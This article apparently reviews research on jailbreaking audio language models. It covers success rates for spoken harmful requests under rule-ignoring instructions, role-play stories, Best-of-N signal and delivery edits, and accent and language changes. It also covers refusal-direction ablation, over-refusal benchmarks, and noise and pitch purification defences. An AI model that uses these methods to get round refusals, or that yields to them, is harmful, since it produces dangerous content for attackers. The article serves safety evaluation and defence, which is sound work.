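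Six volunteers, one man and one woman from each of three groups (Chinese, Indian and White American), then recorded all 246 requests. Their recordings had an average rate of 21.5%, almost the same as the synthetic voice. This partly answers the worry that results from synthetic speech won't hold for human speech, at least for plain requests. Nobody edited the human recordings, and the paper gives only the average over all six speakers, which could hide a difference between their accents.

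Language had a larger effect. Translating the requests into nine other languages, still in a neutral voice, lowered the average rate of harmful answers in every one, to between 6.5% (Russian) and 18.9% (Chinese). Peng and colleagues suspect this is due to a lack of training data in those languages. Qwen2-Audio's rate rose in some languages, from 7.3% in English to 25.2% in Korean and 27.2% in Portuguese.

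### The May 2026 comparison

Feng and colleagues tested newer open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal and two sizes of Mistral's Voxtral. A synthesiser read aloud 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and the models received the audio with no written instruction. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b judged the answers, and its labels agreed well with those of four graduate students (Cohen's kappa of 0.86).

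Three attacks changed the wording and made one attempt per request. Averaged over the ten models, adding instructions to ignore the model's rules succeeded on 17.6% of requests, hiding the request among harmless tasks on 16.5%, and putting it into a role-play story on 37.6%. The rate for plain speech was 7.1%.

The other two attacks are small versions of Best-of-N that use 20 recordings of each request, one plain and 19 randomly varied. The signal version changes speed, pitch, volume, noise, echo and similar properties, mostly by modest amounts (at most about three semitones for pitch). The delivery version has the synthesiser use a random combination of language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speaking rate. An attack succeeds on a request if any of the 20 recordings gets a harmful answer. The signal version succeeded on 22.3% of requests and the delivery version on 45.8%.

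The table gives each model's results in per cent, and the last column gives the benign refusal rate. With 100 requests per model, differences of a few points could be chance.

| Model | Plain speech | 20 signal versions | 20 delivery versions | Story, one attempt | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22 | 62 | 55 | 5 | 6 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1 | 3 | 32 | 12 | 18 |
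| Fun-Audio-Chat | 0 | 3 | 44 | 37 | 14 |
| MiDashengLM | 13 | 37 | 60 | 52 | 5 |
| MOSS-Audio 4B | 1 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 56 |
| MOSS-Audio 8B | 7 | 34 | 59 | 35 | 12 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 2 | 13 | 53 | 20 | 24 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0 | 1 | 24 | 45 | 25 |
| Voxtral Mini | 6 | 24 | 53 | 75 | 10 |
| Voxtral Small | 19 | 40 | 66 | 86 | 1 |
| Average | 7.1 | 22.3 | 45.8 | 37.6 | 17.1 |

Signal edits worked mainly on models that already answered some plain requests. Five models answered at least 6% of plain spoken requests, and signal edits raised each of their rates by 18 to 40 percentage points. Phi-4-multimodal gained 11 points, and the remaining four gained at most 5. Qwen3-Omni answered none of the 100 plain requests and one after 20 signal-edited versions. This suggests that ordinary distortion can get a model to answer borderline requests but has little effect on a model that refuses firmly.

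Changes of delivery also worked on models that refused almost every harmful request in plain speech. The rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 44% on Fun-Audio-Chat and from 2% to 53% on Phi-4-multimodal. The strongest attack varied by model. Stories worked better than changes of delivery on Qwen3-Omni and both Voxtral models, but on Audio Flamingo 3 they produced fewer harmful answers than plain speech. Changes of delivery worked least well on MOSS-Audio 4B, but it also refused 56% of harmless requests, so it seems to refuse indiscriminately.

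### What the 45.8% measures

Feng and colleagues conclude that the way someone speaks a request can substantially change a model's safety behaviour. The delivery attack doesn't isolate that effect, because it also changes the language. Google's translation service translated the request whenever a random draw selected one of nine languages other than English. Of the 1,900 altered recordings, 1,717 (90%) were in those languages and only 183 were in English, fewer than two per request on average.

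An earlier result for DeSTA2.5-Audio suggests that language mattered a lot. In the emotion study, which kept the words in English, no emotion raised the model's jailbreak success rate above 1.3%. In the May 2026 comparison, its rate rose from 1% to 32%. The two experiments used different requests, and the second counts a request as successful if any of 20 attempts works, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of language. But emotion alone is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

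The paper charts the languages, accents and emotions among the successful recordings. Feng and colleagues warn that these charts are descriptive, because a feature can be common among the successes simply by being common among the attempts. They don't report an experiment with all 20 recordings in English, which would separate the effects of accent and emotion from those of language.

Grading is also harder across languages. The judge received the translated request with the answer, but the paper doesn't explain how the four students checked answers in languages they might not read. The good agreement between judge and students may therefore be weaker for the delivery attack than for the others.

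The second difficulty is the number of attempts. The headline compares the best of 20 recordings with a single plain one. If every request had the same chance $p$ of success on each attempt, then

$$1-(1-p)^{20} = 0.458$$

gives $p \approx 3\%$, less than half the 7.1% for plain speech. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the true average must be higher than 3%, and the paper doesn't give it. The average altered recording might have been more effective than the plain one or less effective. The 45.8% shows how much an attacker gains by having many different recordings to try, and an ordinary user with an accent makes only one of them.

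Feng and colleagues don't report the natural control of sending the plain recording 20 times. It would probably have changed little, because they set the models to choose the most probable next word every time. The same recording should therefore get nearly the same answer on every attempt, so repetition alone can't explain the rise from 7.1% to 45.8%.

A more useful control would be 20 fresh readings in the same neutral English voice. Hughes and colleagues found that recordings people can't tell apart can get different answers, so even these readings might succeed on more requests than a single one. The signal edits, which reached 22.3%, are a rough substitute because they keep the voice and the language and leave nearly every word intelligible. By that comparison, about 15 points of the rise could come from having 20 slightly different recordings, and the remaining 23 or so from delivery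 and language together.

The story attack's 37.6% is more striking because it had only one attempt per request. Peng and colleagues' 40 rewordings suggest that wording attacks would also succeed much more often with repeated attempts, though nobody has run 20 different stories on these ten models.

### The time each attack takes

Feng and colleagues timed every stage on their own graphics cards, including preparing the audio, getting the answer and judging it. The last column below divides the average time per request by the success rate to give the time spent per successful jailbreak.

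| Attack | Seconds per request | Success rate (%) | Seconds per broken request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | 3.3 | 7.1 | 47 |
| Story | 11.9 | 37.6 | 32 |
| 20 signal versions | 58.5 | 22.3 | 262 |
| 20 delivery versions | 74.8 | 45.8 | 163 |

The delivery attack takes 22 times as long as a plain request and about five times as long as a story for each request broken. Most of its 75 seconds go into synthesising speech, which an attacker can do in advance. Getting and judging the answers takes about 31 seconds. The extra time matters mainly to someone attacking many requests at once, since a minute or so won't deter anyone who wants one particular answer badly enough.

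Peng and colleagues found a similar trade-off with different hardware and models. The attacks that succeeded on more than 60% of requests typically took at least 100 seconds, while attacks could reach success rates of around 40% in about 10 seconds.

### Commercial voice models

Feng and colleagues tested no commercial systems, and they caution that such systems' filters and live streaming may change the results. JALMBench is one of the few sources that tests commercial models on accents, human recordings, fixed edits and Best-of-N with the same requests. It used the December 2024 version of GPT-4o-Audio. Across the four English accents, the success rate of plain requests was 3.3% to 3.7% for GPT-4o-Audio and 4.1% to 6.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For human recordings, the rates were 3.2% and 5.3% respectively. These differences amount to about six requests at most, which agrees with OpenAI's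 2024 finding that GPT-4o's safety behaviour did not vary across voices.

Best-of-N still broke both models, and it worked on Gemini 2.0 Flash for almost every request. A developer could therefore truthfully report that accents and single edits make no difference to its model, even if the model is easy to break with several hundred attempts.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), dated 8 July, covers the newer voice models GPT-Live-1, the default for paying users, and GPT-Live-1 mini, the default for everyone else. Both can listen while they speak and pass harder tasks to other OpenAI models. The card compares them with the models behind the previous Advanced Voice Mode on two sets of spoken prompts, where a higher score means safer answers.

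The first set comes from real conversations that users agreed to share. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 on requests about illicit behaviour, up from 0.74 for its predecessor, and 0.96 on self-harm, up from 0.89. Its score on emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, a drop that OpenAI describes as not statistically significant. OpenAI made the second set by writing difficult prompts from its safety policies and converting them into speech. The illicit-behaviour score on this set rose from 0.63 to 0.97.

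These gains probably overstate the improvement. OpenAI built the first set around cases where the older models did not yet give ideal answers, and aimed the second at areas where it expected them to do badly. A new model that was no safer overall but failed on different prompts would also score better on these tests. OpenAI warns that the scores don't reflect how often the models fail in ordinary use.

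Recordings of real users should contain some of the accents, background noise and moods that were missing from OpenAI's synthetic tests in 2024, but the card doesn't break the scores down by any of these. It is also unclear whether the model received the recordings or the transcripts, because OpenAI writes that it transcribes the users' audio, generates the model's response and then evaluates it. In the synthetic test, the model received audio.

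The card mentions altered sound once. Testers from inside and outside OpenAI worked in several languages, with the system's filters switched off, and covered "audio-specific perturbations" among other subjects. OpenAI reports that later rounds confirmed its fixes for the problems the testers had found, but it doesn't list the perturbations, count the failures or compare edited recordings with clean ones. In 2024 it stated that noise and echo seemed to weaken GPT-4o's safety behaviour. OpenAI doesn't say in the new card whether that is still true.

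Other safeguards could matter more against repeated attempts. OpenAI checks what the user says and what the model answers during the conversation, and can interrupt an answer, play a spoken warning or end the call. It also monitors for abuse, so an attacker who tries hundreds of versions of one request would probably be noticed. Researchers who test a model through a developer interface may not face the same controls. OpenAI gives no figures for how well the checks work on distorted speech.

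The card also doesn't cover the speech model that OpenAI offers to outside developers. Microsoft sells that model through its cloud service, and its *gpt-realtime-2* page describes it as a speech-to-speech model with built-in reasoning and a version date of 7 May 2026. Companies can build their own voice products on it, so GPT-Live's scores don't show how those products behave.

Google's equivalent for live conversation is Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Its March 2026 model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) mentions a range of safety evaluations and refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, for known limitations. Those limitations may not include problems specific to live speech. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for the same voice model describes two audio benchmarks, neither of which measures refusals. One tests whether the model follows instructions and keeps track of corrections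 through a long conversation, and the other tests comprehension of 1,000 recordings.

In a card dated 26 August, Google DeepMind (2026) lists automated tests, human evaluations and reviews before the release of its newer translation and transcription models. It again refers to Gemini 3 Pro for the evaluation approach and safety policies.

Cheng et al. and Li et al. tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, the newest commercial model in the experiments on edited harmful speech. None of those experiments included GPT-Live, GPT-Realtime-2 or Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and OpenAI's card gives no success rate for harmful requests with added noise, altered speed or pitch, or a different accent. The older results don't show how the newer models would respond, because the developers have since changed the models, the safety training and, in OpenAI's case, the checks that run during a call.

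## Why refusal training misses changes of delivery

Outsiders can't inspect the internal states of GPT-Live or Gemini, so most evidence about why refusals fail comes from open models. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Edited speech may put a model into internal states that its refusal training did not cover, because developers did most of that training on text and clean speech. Each edit may give an attacker another random chance to succeed, and one success is enough. A voice may convey authority or distress that changes how the model interprets the request. Some models may refuse so weakly that almost any change makes them answer. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model.

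### Where a model refuses a spoken request

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested whether a spoken refusal depends on a model's sound-processing parts or on the text model behind them. They had a synthesiser read 588 harmful requests aloud in one clean voice and paired each with a harmless request on the same subject, such as how incident responders contain malware. They then measured how strongly the model leaned towards refusing, using the scores it gave to possible first words of its answer:

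$$G = \log\sum_{t\in R} e^{z_t} - \log\sum_{t\in C} e^{z_t}$$

Here $R$ is a list of refusing openings such as "I'm" and "Sorry", $C$ is a list of complying openings such as "Sure" and "Here", and $z_t$ is the model's score for opening $t$. $G$ is the refusal margin, and $e^G$ is the odds of a refusing opening against a complying one. On harmful requests, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni had an average margin of 6.85, or odds of about 940 to 1.

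At each layer they tested, Foo and Lee averaged the model's internal vectors separately for harmful and harmless requests and took the difference as a direction. They then deleted that direction from the vectors while the model processed requests on four subjects they had left out when computing it. At layer 16 of 28, this cut Qwen2.5-Omni's margin from 6.85 to −0.25, slightly in favour of complying. Deleting the equivalent direction at the projector, where sound enters the language model, changed the margin by only 0.013. Deleting a direction computed from typed requests had 99% as much effect on speech as deleting the speech direction, so the model seems to refuse speech with much the same internal signal as text. In the four other models they compared, the largest effects were also in the middle or late layers.

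Foo and Lee changed the internal state and observed the result, so this is causal evidence. However, their harmless requests came from templates, so they differed from the harmful ones in phrasing as well as harm. With naturally phrased harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. The margin also covers only the first word. Deleting the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of DeSTA2.5-Audio's.

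Foo and Lee did not use edited or emotional speech, but their result makes it likely that a change of delivery weakens refusals by altering what reaches the middle layers of the language model.

### Sounds the training did not cover

The best-known evidence for the unfamiliar-input explanation comes from Cheng and colleagues, who looked inside three of the models in Jailbreak-AudioBench: Qwen2-Audio (robust), MiniCPM-o-2.6 (intermediate) and SALMONN-7B (vulnerable). They plotted the vectors for the edited and unedited explicit questions at the audio encoder and at several layers of the language model.

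At the encoder, all three models grouped the recordings by type of edit, so a question with crowd noise lay closer to other questions with crowd noise than to the same question without it. In Qwen2-Audio, the recordings had regrouped by meaning by layer 8, and by layer 31 the edited versions lay around the originals with little separation. MiniCPM-o-2.6 started to regroup them earlier but never finished, and its recordings were still somewhat scattered at layer 27. SALMONN-7B kept the edits in separate clusters through layer 31. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Qwen2-Audio normalises edited speech and that SALMONN-7B is vulnerable because it does not.

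The plots use t-SNE, which starts by turning distances between vectors into probabilities of being neighbours:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector for recording $i$, and $\sigma_i$ controls how far away a neighbour can be. The software sets $\sigma_i$ separately for each recording so that all recordings have about the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves points around a flat page until their neighbours match those among the original vectors.

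A clear cluster in such a plot is therefore fair evidence that its members have similar vectors. The width of a cluster and the gap between two clusters mean little, because the method stretches dense groups and squeezes sparse ones. Changing the number of neighbours can also change the picture. Cheng and colleagues got the same pattern with UMAP, but UMAP also preserves neighbours, so it shares some of these weaknesses.

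Even a perfect plot of the vectors could not show whether the edits weaken refusals. Each vector holds thousands of numbers, but Foo and Lee's result suggests that the refusal margin depends heavily on a single direction. Two recordings could be close together in the plot yet fall on opposite sides of the boundary between refusing and answering, or be far apart because one contains machine noise, even if they don't differ along that direction.

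Cheng and colleagues' success rates give further reasons for doubt. SALMONN-7B kept its clusters apart for every type of edit, yet some edits raised its rate of harmful answers by about 21 points and the gentlest intonation edit lowered it by 27.6. Separate clusters may explain why edits change this model's behaviour, but not why some edits make harmful answers more common. Qwen2-Audio's clusters merged, but 32 combinations of edits still got harmful answers to about half the questions. With only three models, any other difference between them could account for the pattern, such as the lack of safety training in the text model underneath SALMONN.

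Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, found a similar change between layers using numbers instead of plots. They belong to the Monash University group that had tested typed questions with noise clips. They trained simple classifiers to tell a speaker's age group, gender or emotion from the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-Omni and Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio. These classifiers worked well on layers 0 to 6, did noticeably worse at layer 7 and ended near chance, but classifiers for what the speaker wanted improved sharply at layer 7. The researchers think that training these models to respond to content suppresses information about the speaker.

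In Qwen2.5-Omni, much of the information about delivery fades around layer 7, while the refusal margin depends mainly on layers 14 to 26. This may be why no emotion in the emotion study raised the model's rate of harmful answers above 0.4%. But the classifiers were linear and worked on an average over the whole recording, so they could have missed information that was in a different form or in one short stretch of speech.

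Another experiment supports the unfamiliar-input explanation. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), researchers trained NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3 further on harmless recordings, which weakened the refusal signal in its late layers. When they used written transcripts of the same material instead, the signal persisted. They argue that this model's internal representations of audio are far from the region where text training set the boundary for refusals. In Qwen2.5-Omni, where they say speech and text representations overlap, both kinds of training weakened the signal.

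The comparison between audio and transcripts is causal, but the explanation based on distance relies on two models that differ in many other ways. The experiment also tested further training, not edits to a recording. Its results do fit those in Jailbreak-AudioBench, where most edits raised the rate of harmful answers from R1-AQA, a further-trained version of Qwen2-Audio.

Researchers still disagree about how much speech differs from text inside these models. *SARSteer* (2025) tried to make a model refuse harmful speech more often by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's vectors while it runs. Directions taken from speech failed because harmful and harmless spoken questions stayed apart at every layer, leaving no overlap from which to define a useful direction. *SARSteer* therefore took the refusal signal from text. Foo and Lee, however, added a direction taken from speech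 to harmless requests in Qwen2.5-Omni and raised the refusal margin by 7.24. The two results may be compatible, since a defence has to change the whole answer and Foo and Lee measured only its opening.

The same technique could directly test a change of delivery. Suppose a model refuses a request spoken calmly but answers it when the speaker sounds panicked. A researcher could measure how far the calm version's vector extends along the refusal direction at layer 16, then set the panicked version to the same value. If the refusal returned, panic must have worked by weakening that signal; otherwise, it must have worked in some other way. Foo and Lee showed that this kind of repair is possible. After deleting the direction, they restored each request's original value and recovered 95% of the lost margin on average.

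In related work on Qwen2-Audio, Qian and Li probed the model's internal states and copied them between runs (activation patching). They describe these analyses as exploratory and a source of hypotheses. There is therefore good causal evidence of where in the model refusals of clean speech depend on its internal state, but weak causal evidence of how delivery changes those refusals.

### Another draw each time

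Under the lottery explanation, audio jailbreaks can work without any weakness specific to speech. If the chance of a harmful answer varies from one recording to the next, an attacker who makes enough recordings will eventually find one that gets a harmful answer. Hughes and colleagues found that random edits got harmful answers to 3 to 4.75 times as many requests as the same number of unedited repeats. Variation between recordings could produce this gain even if the edits don't weaken refusals.

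Suppose that 5% of the recordings of any request, edited or not, have a 15% chance of getting a harmful answer, and the rest have none. A single attempt then succeeds 0.75% of the time with or without an edit, so edits have no effect on average. After 500 attempts with a fresh edit each time, about 98% of requests would have gotten at least one harmful answer. If each request's unedited recording were repeated 500 times instead, only about 5% would, because the other 95% of recordings have no chance of working.

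The 15% in this example matches the average rate at which Hughes and colleagues' successful recordings worked a second time. That rate is too low for a successful edit to have removed the refusal, but it is much higher than the success rate of a typical attempt on Gemini, so recordings do seem to differ in how likely they are to work. Best-of-N still worked at temperature 0, where the model has little randomness of its own, because each new recording is another chance to succeed.

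When each request is tried once, random variation in a model's answers can't produce a large difference between two averages over many requests, because it would help some requests and hurt others. Yet a very angry voice raised MiniCPM-o-2.6's rate of harmful answers about fivefold in the emotion study, and Qian and Li's panicked voice raised Qwen2-Audio's more than ninefold. Qian and Li's six deliveries also mostly worked on the same requests, whereas independent random draws would have spread the successes more widely.

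Qian and Li also ran Best-of-N on Qwen2-Audio with the same requests and judges. It succeeded on 41.0% of requests with about 7,000 edits, while their six deliveries succeeded on 46.3%. If both methods were only drawing at random, six draws could hardly match 7,000. But their version of Best-of-N succeeded on just 13.2% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 71% in the original study. Qian and Li attribute the gap to their stricter scoring, but their version of the attack may also have been weaker, so the comparison is less decisive than it looks.

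Most single edits had little average effect on GPT-4o and Gemini, so Best-of-N's success against them is probably mostly due to chance over many attempts. Chance explains less of the results for Qwen2-Audio in Qian and Li's test and MiniCPM-o-2.6 in the emotion study.

### Refusals with little to spare

The same disturbance can have very different effects on two models if one starts closer to answering. In Foo and Lee's test, Audio Flamingo 3's average refusal margin was 2.97, or odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of refusing. An edit that lowered the margin by 3 would bring those odds to about even, but would leave Qwen2.5-Omni's at 47 to 1.

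Foo and Lee's deletion experiment shows something close to this. Deleting the direction lowered the margin by 5.6 to 7.7 in the four models they tested on new subjects. Subtracting these changes from the starting margins puts Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral Mini slightly below zero, and 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals and 49% of Voxtral Mini's became harmful answers. DeSTA2.5-Audio and Ultravox stay above zero, and 0% and 10% of their refusals became harmful answers. The subtraction is approximate because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs.

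Feng and colleagues also tested three of these models in their May 2026 comparison, so the margins can be compared with the effect of ordinary signal edits. The last two columns give the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model | Refusal margin, clean speech | Plain speech | Any of 20 signal edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2.97 | 22 | 62 |
| Voxtral Mini | 4.08 | 6 | 24 |
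| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 8.18 | 1 | 3 |

The edits worked better on models with smaller margins. This is a correlation across three models, and margins aren't strictly comparable between models that tend to begin their answers differently. Ultravox doesn't fit the pattern, since it had the largest margin in Foo and Lee's test, at 13.12, but Roh and colleagues' room reverberation raised its rate of harmful answers from 1% to 28%. That reverberation was far harsher than Feng and colleagues' edits and may have garbled many of the words, so a model's margin on clear speech may be a poor guide to its effect.

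According to Foo and Lee, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni use the same text model, Qwen2.5-7B, but Qwen2.5-Omni refused all of the harmful requests in their test and Audio Flamingo 3 refused 68%. This suggests that the weaker refusal comes from the parts that process sound or from later training. Foo and Lee also tried LLaMA-Omni but left it out because it refused almost nothing.

The other explanations can still apply when a model's refusal is weak, because something has to move it from refusing to complying. Weak refusal explains why the size of an edit's effect often reflects the model more than the edit.

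### What a voice implies

People respond to how someone asks. A frightened caller may get help faster than a calm one, and people can mistake a confident voice for authority. Yu and colleagues based their vocal styles on psychological theories of this kind of influence, and argue that a persuasive voice makes a model more likely to comply. But when they tested an authoritative voice without a story, it had almost no effect on GPT-4o.

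Qian and Li's results fit this explanation less well than they first seem to. Panic might make a request sound urgent, and a commanding voice might suggest authority, but fast speech conveys neither, and a whisper suggests secrecy at most. Yet all five unusual deliveries had similar success rates. If the model were responding to meaning, urgency should help different requests than authority does. The pattern looks more like a general reaction to unusual speech. A clearer test would compare a panicked voice with one that is equally unusual in pitch and pace but conveys no emotion.

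Refusals of harmless requests are another check, because a model that took a frightened voice as a sign of real need should refuse fewer of them. *AOR-Bench* contains 500 requests that sound harmful alone but are harmless when heard with background sounds from scenes such as a farm, a kitchen or an emergency. Twelve models wrongly refused between 17.8% (Qwen2-Audio) and 66.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) of these requests.

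In the benchmark, faster speech moved Gemini's and MiMo-V2-Omni's refusals in opposite directions. Emotional speech also moved Gemini's and Qwen3-Omni's refusals in opposite directions, but within each model, fear and happiness moved them the same way. Since fear and happiness imply opposite things, the models were probably reacting to emotional speech in general and not to what each emotion implied. Gemini's largest change with emotion was only 2.7 points, or about 14 requests in 500, which could be chance.

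The speaker's gender mattered more. Qwen3-Omni wrongly refused 49.8% of requests in a male voice and 41.8% in a female one, and for MiMo-V2-Omni the rates were 48.1% and 41.7%. In StyleBreak, which tested other models, male voices got more harmful answers than female ones, so a male voice doesn't consistently make models stricter or more lenient.

Some of these differences may come from variation between runs. *AOR-Bench* gives MiMo-V2-Omni's ordinary refusal rate as 45.4% in its main results and 43.2% in a later experiment, and Gemini 3's as 43.8% and 31.2%. The paper doesn't explain the gap for Gemini 3, which is larger than any effect of voice it reports. It reports no consistent pattern or very obvious effect of delivery across models, and suggests that current models are still poor at picking up fine details of sound.

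The background sound determined whether the request was harmless, but it influenced the models less than it should have. When the researchers added a written description of the scene, every model's average refusal rate fell. In VoxSafeBench, Wang and colleagues similarly found that models usually failed to act on cues they could hear in voices and surroundings. This makes it less likely that a hint of authority in the voice often gets a model to answer, though a cue could still affect whether a model refuses without changing its answer in any sensible way.

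*AOR-Bench* also includes a causal test of refusals in three open models. The test took the average difference between the internal vectors of refused and answered requests, and subtracted it while the models ran. The models wrongly refused fewer harmless requests, but they also refused fewer harmful ones. This internal signal seems to control how readily a model refuses in general, largely regardless of whether a refusal is justified. If a change of delivery acts on that signal, it could make a model more lenient towards both harmless and harmful requests. Nobody has shown this by testing the same deliveries on both kinds of request and checking whether their refusal rates change together.

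### Whether attention to delivery makes a model safer

Developers could try to close the gap by teaching models to take account of delivery. This might make the models more careful with a child or a distressed caller, or it might give an attacker another way to influence them.

*ParaBridge* starts from the gap between recognizing how a speaker sounds and adjusting the answer to it. In one test, Qwen3-Omni correctly answered 52.8% of questions about vocal features such as emotion. But when a question about something risky, such as using a kitchen knife, came in a child's voice, the model adjusted its answer only 6.1% of the time. Across the six tasks of this kind in VoxSafeBench, it took the audio cue into account in 14.6% of its answers. A written reminder to listen to how the speaker sounds raised this to 29.0%.

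The researchers then trained the model to behave without the reminder as it did with it. The model wrote answers without the reminder. At each word, the software compared the probabilities the model gave to possible next words with those it would have given with the reminder, and adjusted the model to reduce the difference. Training raised the rate to 40.3%. The researchers also tested the model with the same words but a harmless cue, for example by having an adult ask a child's question. The trained model was needlessly cautious in 3.4% of these cases, compared with 6.1% for the original model with the reminder, so it had not simply learned to refuse more.

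Yang, Wang and colleagues got larger gains on a narrower test. They wrote 70 questions that are safe for an adult but risky for a child, such as how to trim a dog's nails, and had synthetic children's voices ask them. Qwen2.5-Omni gave an answer suited to a child 7% of the time, and Kimi-Audio did so 4% of the time. They then trained both models on pairs of recordings in which different speakers asked the same question and needed different answers. The rates rose to 97% and 99%, although the training included none of the 70 questions. The models' general helpfulness score fell by about one point out of 100.

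By these measures, models that attend to delivery are safer. But the training also teaches a model to give fuller answers to certain voices. A child could use a voice changer to get the adult answer, which would be correct if the voice were real. This risk is small because the information is harmless to adults. It would be more serious if developers taught models to refuse less often when speakers sound like doctors or police officers, since an attacker can choose any voice.

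Training of this kind may also work less well on unfamiliar sounds. When the right answer depended on the speaker's gender, the trained Kimi-Audio answered suitably 96.5% of the time on speech from the synthesiser used in its training, but 75.0% and 68.5% of the time on speech from two others. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate fell much less, staying at 90% or above.

Neither study's main experiments include harmful requests in a persuasive or emotional voice, so they can't show whether the trained models became easier to sway. Qwen2.5-Omni would be a good model to test because, before the extra training, delivery had little effect on its responses and emotional voices hardly changed its refusals. Feng and colleagues have published their emotional recordings, and Yang, Wang and colleagues have published their code, so a researcher could run the same harmful requests through the model before and after training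 to see whether an angry voice starts to get past its refusals.

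## Cleaning and normalising the sound before the model hears it

If an edit weakens a refusal by putting a model into an unfamiliar state, a developer may be able to repair the sound instead of changing the model. Software would level the loudness, remove the noise or correct the pitch of every recording before it reaches the encoder. This requires no retraining, so a company that only rents access to a model could do it too. In their May 2026 comparison, Feng and colleagues call this purification and distinguish it from defences that add a signal designed to trigger the model's own refusals.

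At best, cleaning returns the rate of harmful answers to what it was for the unedited audio. A model that answers a harmful request in plain speech will also answer the cleaned version. Cleaning could even raise the rate where an edit had made the requests hard to follow. In Jailbreak-AudioBench, crowd noise made Qwen2-Audio give fewer harmful answers, so removing the noise might raise the rate again.

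### Loudness

A leveller measures how loud a recording is and multiplies every sample by whatever number brings it to a fixed target. Suppose an attacker makes a recording ten times louder. The power rises a hundredfold, and since

$$20\log_{10} 10 = 10\log_{10} 100 = 20$$

the recording is now 20 decibels louder. The leveller multiplies it by 0.1 and gets the original back, apart from rounding.

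Levelling can't undo a volume increase that clipped the recording. If the volume was raised tenfold, a peak of 0.3 on the usual scale of −1 to 1 should become 3 but is cut off at 1, and levelling then reduces it to 0.1. Every peak above 0.1 in the original comes back flat, and the flattening adds buzzing harmonics to the voice. Repair software can guess the missing peaks from the surrounding samples, but it can't recover their true values.

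Scaling the whole recording by a single multiplier can't undo an edit to part of it, such as the "emphasis" edit in Jailbreak-AudioBench. A leveller that works on short stretches could, but it would also turn up the background noise in pauses and flatten some of the speaker's own emphasis.

### Resampling and filtering

Most open models already resample their input, which removes AJailBench's inaudible high tone if the software resamples properly. A filter that blocks very low frequencies removes the low tone. Neither helps against crowd noise, music or another voice, because those sounds occupy the same frequencies as the request.

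A narrower filter would remove more noise, but it would also muffle consonants, as Multi-AudioJail's whisper effect did. Resampling can't reverse a change of speed unless the software knows the original speed.

### Noise and reverberation

A simple noise remover estimates the background from the pauses between words and subtracts that estimate from the spectrogram. This works well for a steady hum, which is the same during pauses as during speech. It works less well for crowd noise, which changes from moment to moment. If a second person is talking, the software also has to work out which one is the user. The software can't recover words that the noise covered completely. Neural noise removers sometimes fill such gaps with plausible speech, so the model may receive a clear sentence that nobody said.

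The faint machine noise that had a large effect on SALMONN-13B would probably be among the easiest noises to remove, because machines tend to hum steadily.

A single echo is easy to undo if the software knows its strength $\alpha$ and delay $\Delta t$. The edited recording is $y(t) = x(t) + \alpha\,x(t-\Delta t)$, so

$$x(t) = y(t) - \alpha\,x(t-\Delta t)$$

The start of the recording has no echo yet, so the software uses it to remove the echo from the next part. Small errors in estimating the echo's strength do little harm. If the true strength is 0.3 and the software estimates 0.25, an echo of about 0.05 remains, 26 decibels below the speech.

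Reverberation is much harder to remove. A room that takes 0.6 seconds to go quiet has an impulse response of about 9,600 numbers at 16,000 samples per second, none of which the software is given. Dereverberation programs usually estimate the decaying tail of each sound and subtract it, which leaves some of the tail behind and damages some of the speech. But reverberation accounted for most of the increase in harmful answers in Multi-AudioJail, so a good dereverberator could reduce them far more there than a leveller could in most experiments.

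### Pitch and speaking rate

Take a man who speaks at 120 hertz and raise the recording by 8 semitones:

$$120 \times 2^{8/12} \approx 190 \text{ hertz}$$

The raised pitch is ordinary for a woman, so a corrector that checks only pitch can't distinguish this recording from an unedited one and would leave it unchanged. A more careful corrector could also check the resonances of the mouth and throat. Simple pitch-shifting software moves these up by 59% too, far more than the usual difference between men and women. Better software leaves the resonances where they were, which removes this clue.

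The corrector can avoid the problem by moving every voice to the same pitch, for example 160 hertz. It would raise the man's original recording by 5 semitones and lower the edited version by 3, so both would end up at the same pitch. This is normalisation. It doesn't require knowing which recordings an attacker has edited, but it puts every honest user's voice through a pitch shifter.

Shifting the pitch of a whole recording by the same amount keeps its pattern of rises and falls, so it can't undo the rising "intonation" edit. Flattening the pattern would undo the edit, but it would also remove the rise that marks a question in English and change the words in Mandarin.

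Speaking rate has the same problem. Some people talk fast, so the corrector must stretch or shorten everyone's speech to one rate. Software that speeds up a recording without changing its pitch typically drops short pieces of the waveform. Slowing the recording down again repeats the remaining pieces but doesn't restore a brief consonant that was dropped. Correcting the rate would also miss much of the effect Qian and Li found, since slow whispered and commanding speech worked nearly as well as fast speech.

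### Why accent and emotion survive

Levelling, filtering, noise removal and a shift to 160 hertz either change the whole recording uniformly or remove sounds other than the voice. They can't add or remove an accent, so a Nigerian accent remains after all four. They also leave the unsteady pitch, uneven pauses and breathy or strained voice that make a speaker sound panicked.

Removing a speaker's accent and tone requires rebuilding the speech. A speech recogniser can transcribe the words, and a synthesiser can read them out in one standard voice. But this turns the audio language model back into a cascade, where a recogniser supplies the words to a language model, with speech synthesis added in between. A developer who has a transcript might as well send it straight to the language model.

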